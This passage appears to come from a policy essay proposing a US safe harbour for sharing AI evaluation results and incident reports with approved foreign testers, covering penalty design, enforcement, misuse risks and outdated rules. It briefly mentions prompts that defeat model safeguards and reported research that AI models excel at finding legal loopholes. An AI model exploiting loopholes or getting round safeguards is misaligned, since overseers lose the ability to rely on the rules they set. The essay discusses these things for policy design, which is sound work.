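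*D*\* = [1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) / *F*′(*x*\*)

The starting penalty should be lower when a little more activity sharply raises the risk of a violation.

The hypothetical laboratory from the first section earns 10 from each exchange with foreign evaluators and knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 9. Suppose that six exchanges is best for society and that one more would do 10 worth of harm. At six, the chance of a violation is one half, and each further exchange raises it by one sixth. The formula gives a starting penalty of (½ × 10) ÷ ⅙, or 30.

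| Penalty for exceeding the limit | Exchanges the laboratory makes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 120, however large the excess | 3 | 30 |
| 60, plus 10 for each exchange over the limit | 3 | 30 |
| 30, plus 10 for each exchange over the limit | 6 | 37.5 |
| 20 for each exchange over the limit | 6 | 45 |
| 10 for each exchange over the limit | 9 or 10 | 60 |

With a starting penalty of 30, the laboratory makes all six exchanges, even though the rule is as vague as before. If the limit is instead narrowed to between 5 and 7 and the fine stays at 120, the laboratory makes only five. The penalty of 20 per exchange comes from another of Calfee and Craswell's formulas, which removes the starting penalty and multiplies the extra harm by one over the chance of a violation. That multiplier is two here, and without it the penalty is too low and the laboratory makes too many exchanges.

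The calculation assumes that a small excess does little harm. That is reasonable for a late record or a defensible mistake in classifying a document, but one email containing a method for making a pathogen could do enormous harm. Low starting penalties therefore suit honest errors that the sender reports promptly, and the full penalty should remain for weapons information and deliberate breaches. Reform would matter most for strict civil liability, which doesn't protect honest mistakes as the criminal law applied in John Roth's case already did.

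How an agency chooses its cases also affects overcompliance. Baker and Raskolnikov study targeted enforcement, in which an agency is more likely to pursue people who fall further short of what the law requires. Suppose a company's precautions score 50 out of 100, and each point below the legal requirement adds one percentage point to the chance of a penalty. If the law clearly requires 50, the company faces no penalty. If the law is equally likely to require 30 or 70, the average requirement is still 50, but the company now faces a 10% chance of a penalty, because being 20 points above the lower requirement does not offset the 20% chance of a penalty under the higher one.

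Uncertainty about how often inspectors will come, or how large the fine will be, does not have this effect. If the average stays the same, a company that cares only about expected costs is no worse off. This partly answers Verdier's worry about evaders, since a government that wants to keep evaders uncertain can hide its inspection plans and still explain what the rule means. The answer is only partial because a manager who fears prison cares about more than averages, and secret inspections don't stop anyone from designing a scheme around the rule's wording.

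Baker and Raskolnikov measure what uncertainty costs companies, not how much lawful activity companies give up. They cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three quarters of the businesses said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on tax planning. Clearer wording would also help the invented laboratory even under the better penalties, where it expects to gain 37.5 or 45, compared with 60 when it knows that the limit is six.

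### An outline safe harbour

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed an exception for foreign specialists who help with weapons evaluations. A broader US safe harbour could cover the results of many kinds of evaluation, as well as incident reports, that organisations send to approved bodies abroad. It might have these terms:

| Part | Outline |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help people find, fix and contain dangerous faults in AI systems; officials resolve doubts about the permitted items in favour of sharing |
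| Senders | Developers, universities and testers that register once and name a responsible person |
| Recipients | Foreign government testing bodies and incident authorities on a public list, and private testers they vouch for; for incidents, also whoever runs the affected system |
| Permitted | Test questions, methods and results; access to a model on the sender's computers; details needed to reproduce or repair a fault |
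| Barred without a licence | Model weights and training code; working instructions for biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons; dealings with blocked persons, except a basic warning about an incident |
| Reliance | A sender may trust the list and the information it ordinarily has, unless it knows or has reason to know something is wrong |
| Records | Who received what, when and why, kept for five years |
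| Audit | Officials check a sample each year; no penalty for an honest mistake that the sender reports within 30 days |
| Changes and expiry | Thirty days' notice of changes; expiry after three years unless renewed; exchanges already made stay protected |

The reliance term borrows from OFAC's 2022 guidance for banks, and the treatment of honest mistakes applies Calfee and Craswell's lower penalty for slight breaches. Model weights stay barred because a mistake with them may be impossible to undo. Developers lose control of weights once they are published (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

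The Commerce Department could write an exception to its export rules, but the State Department controls some weapons data and OFAC administers sanctions. All three would have to adopt the exception's terms, and the Justice Department would have to agree not to prosecute people who met them. Otherwise, a company would be in HSBC's position, encouraged by one part of the government without any promise from another.

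### Four difficult users

A malicious applicant might set up a "testing institute" to obtain dangerous methods. Registering as a sender would not help it, because it could still send material abroad only to approved recipients. It would do better to persuade a listed government body to vouch for it. That body should therefore have to check who owns the institute and be held responsible for its choice. The applicant could also stage an incident and demand technical details as the victim, so senders should give victims only what they need to fix the vulnerability. None of this would stop someone willing to lie and break the law, as Roth was, but the records would make an investigation easier.

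A cautious company lawyer could settle most questions by looking up the recipient, checking what the company wants to send and filing a short record. The hard case is when a model gives a new, unclassified answer that might amount to working instructions for a weapon. The lawyer will probably send AISI the score and a general description but withhold the text until a licence arrives, which would still delay some useful information.

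She may also refuse everything. The safe harbour lowers the company's legal risk but doesn't give it a reason to share, just as a licence lets a bank process a small charity payment but doesn't make the payment profitable. A company that fears annoying officials may also hold back even with complete legal protection. The government could promise to put any request not to share in writing, with a reason and an end date, though some officials would probably still make such requests by phone.

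An evaluator in a non-allied country would gain the least. Suppose a tester in Shanghai finds that a type of prompt defeats the safeguards on several American models. She can warn the developers if Chinese law allows it, but they cannot use the safe harbour to send her unpublished results because her institute is not on the list. She could still receive general findings and anything that needs no licence. For the rest, a developer could apply for a licence, and the decision would have a deadline.

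A list of approved institutions could also increase overcompliance, because a lawyer might conclude that only exchanges with those institutions are lawful. Canada's list of risky institutions had a similar effect, leaving universities worried about everyone who wasn't on it. The text should state plainly that the safe harbour only adds protection, so absence from the list is no reason to refuse an otherwise lawful exchange, though some lawyers will refuse anyway.

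A sudden government order is the hardest test for a safe harbour. If the safe harbour had existed on 12 June 2026, the letter to Anthropic could have suspended it along with everything else. One remedy is to presume that an order restricting a model leaves the safe harbour in place unless the order expressly suspends it. AISI could then have kept testing Fable 5 during the shutdown. In an emergency suspension, officials could name the recipient or type of information that worries them, and the suspension could lapse after 14 days unless they give written reasons for extending it.

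But an agency that can write an exception can usually withdraw it, so only Congress could make these limits last. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with proportionate emergency powers and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. To the objection that industry or politicians could capture the agency, Rasser replies that the June order already let one company's unverified claims determine what happened to another's product. That is a strong argument for a fixed procedure, but it is less clear that a new agency would be slower than the Commerce Department to impose a broad order when officials are frightened.

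### When precise rules go out of date

The safe harbour depends on lists of organisations and permitted items, which go out of date. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart both changed their names in 2025, so a 2024 rule that named them without mentioning successors might have left lawyers in doubt within a year. The outline begins with a purpose because a tester may soon want to send a kind of record that is not a question, a method or a result.

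*The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how rules fail when they rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule-maker cares about. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as computers capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised the limit to 85,000 million, more than 400 times higher. By then, buyers could also link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed a restricted one. The government kept using this measure until 2006.

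Precise definitions can also be too broad from the start. Nevada's 2011 law defined driverless cars so broadly that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

AI rules often treat the computing power used to train a model as a proxy for how dangerous it is, as China's draft export controls do with their limit of 10²⁶ operations. But better methods let developers get more ability from the same computing power. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5. A fixed limit therefore lets increasingly capable models through, while also catching models that are no longer remarkable. China's vaguer criterion, "globally leading" abilities, at least adjusts as models improve.

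Companies can also design products to get around a numerical limit. After the United States restricted Nvidia's advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia modified them to meet the limits and sold the new versions in China. A year later the Commerce Department restricted those as well, and the new rules took effect less than a week after they were announced. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that she would control any chip they redesigned around the limit "the very next day."

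Rapid updates keep a rule accurate, but they also give companies good reason to expect more restrictions, and that expectation is one cause of overcompliance. A government could reduce this conflict by adding approved recipients or permitted items immediately but giving notice before removing any, except in an emergency.

*Can We Rely on Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports research suggesting that leading AI models are exceptionally good at finding loopholes, while legal systems are slow to close them. Officials could ask several models to look for loopholes in a draft safe harbour before publishing it.

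Rules can also rely less on any single number. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using computing power as a filter that triggers closer examination, with a procedure for updating it. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can already amend the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as organisations instead of regulating particular models or uses.

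Like the Carnegie proposal, the outline safe harbour approves organisations and needs no computing limit. This means nobody can design a model to stay just under a limit, but a company could still give a favoured foreign customer early access and call it an evaluation. The yearly audit could look for this by checking whether the recipient ran tests and sent back findings.
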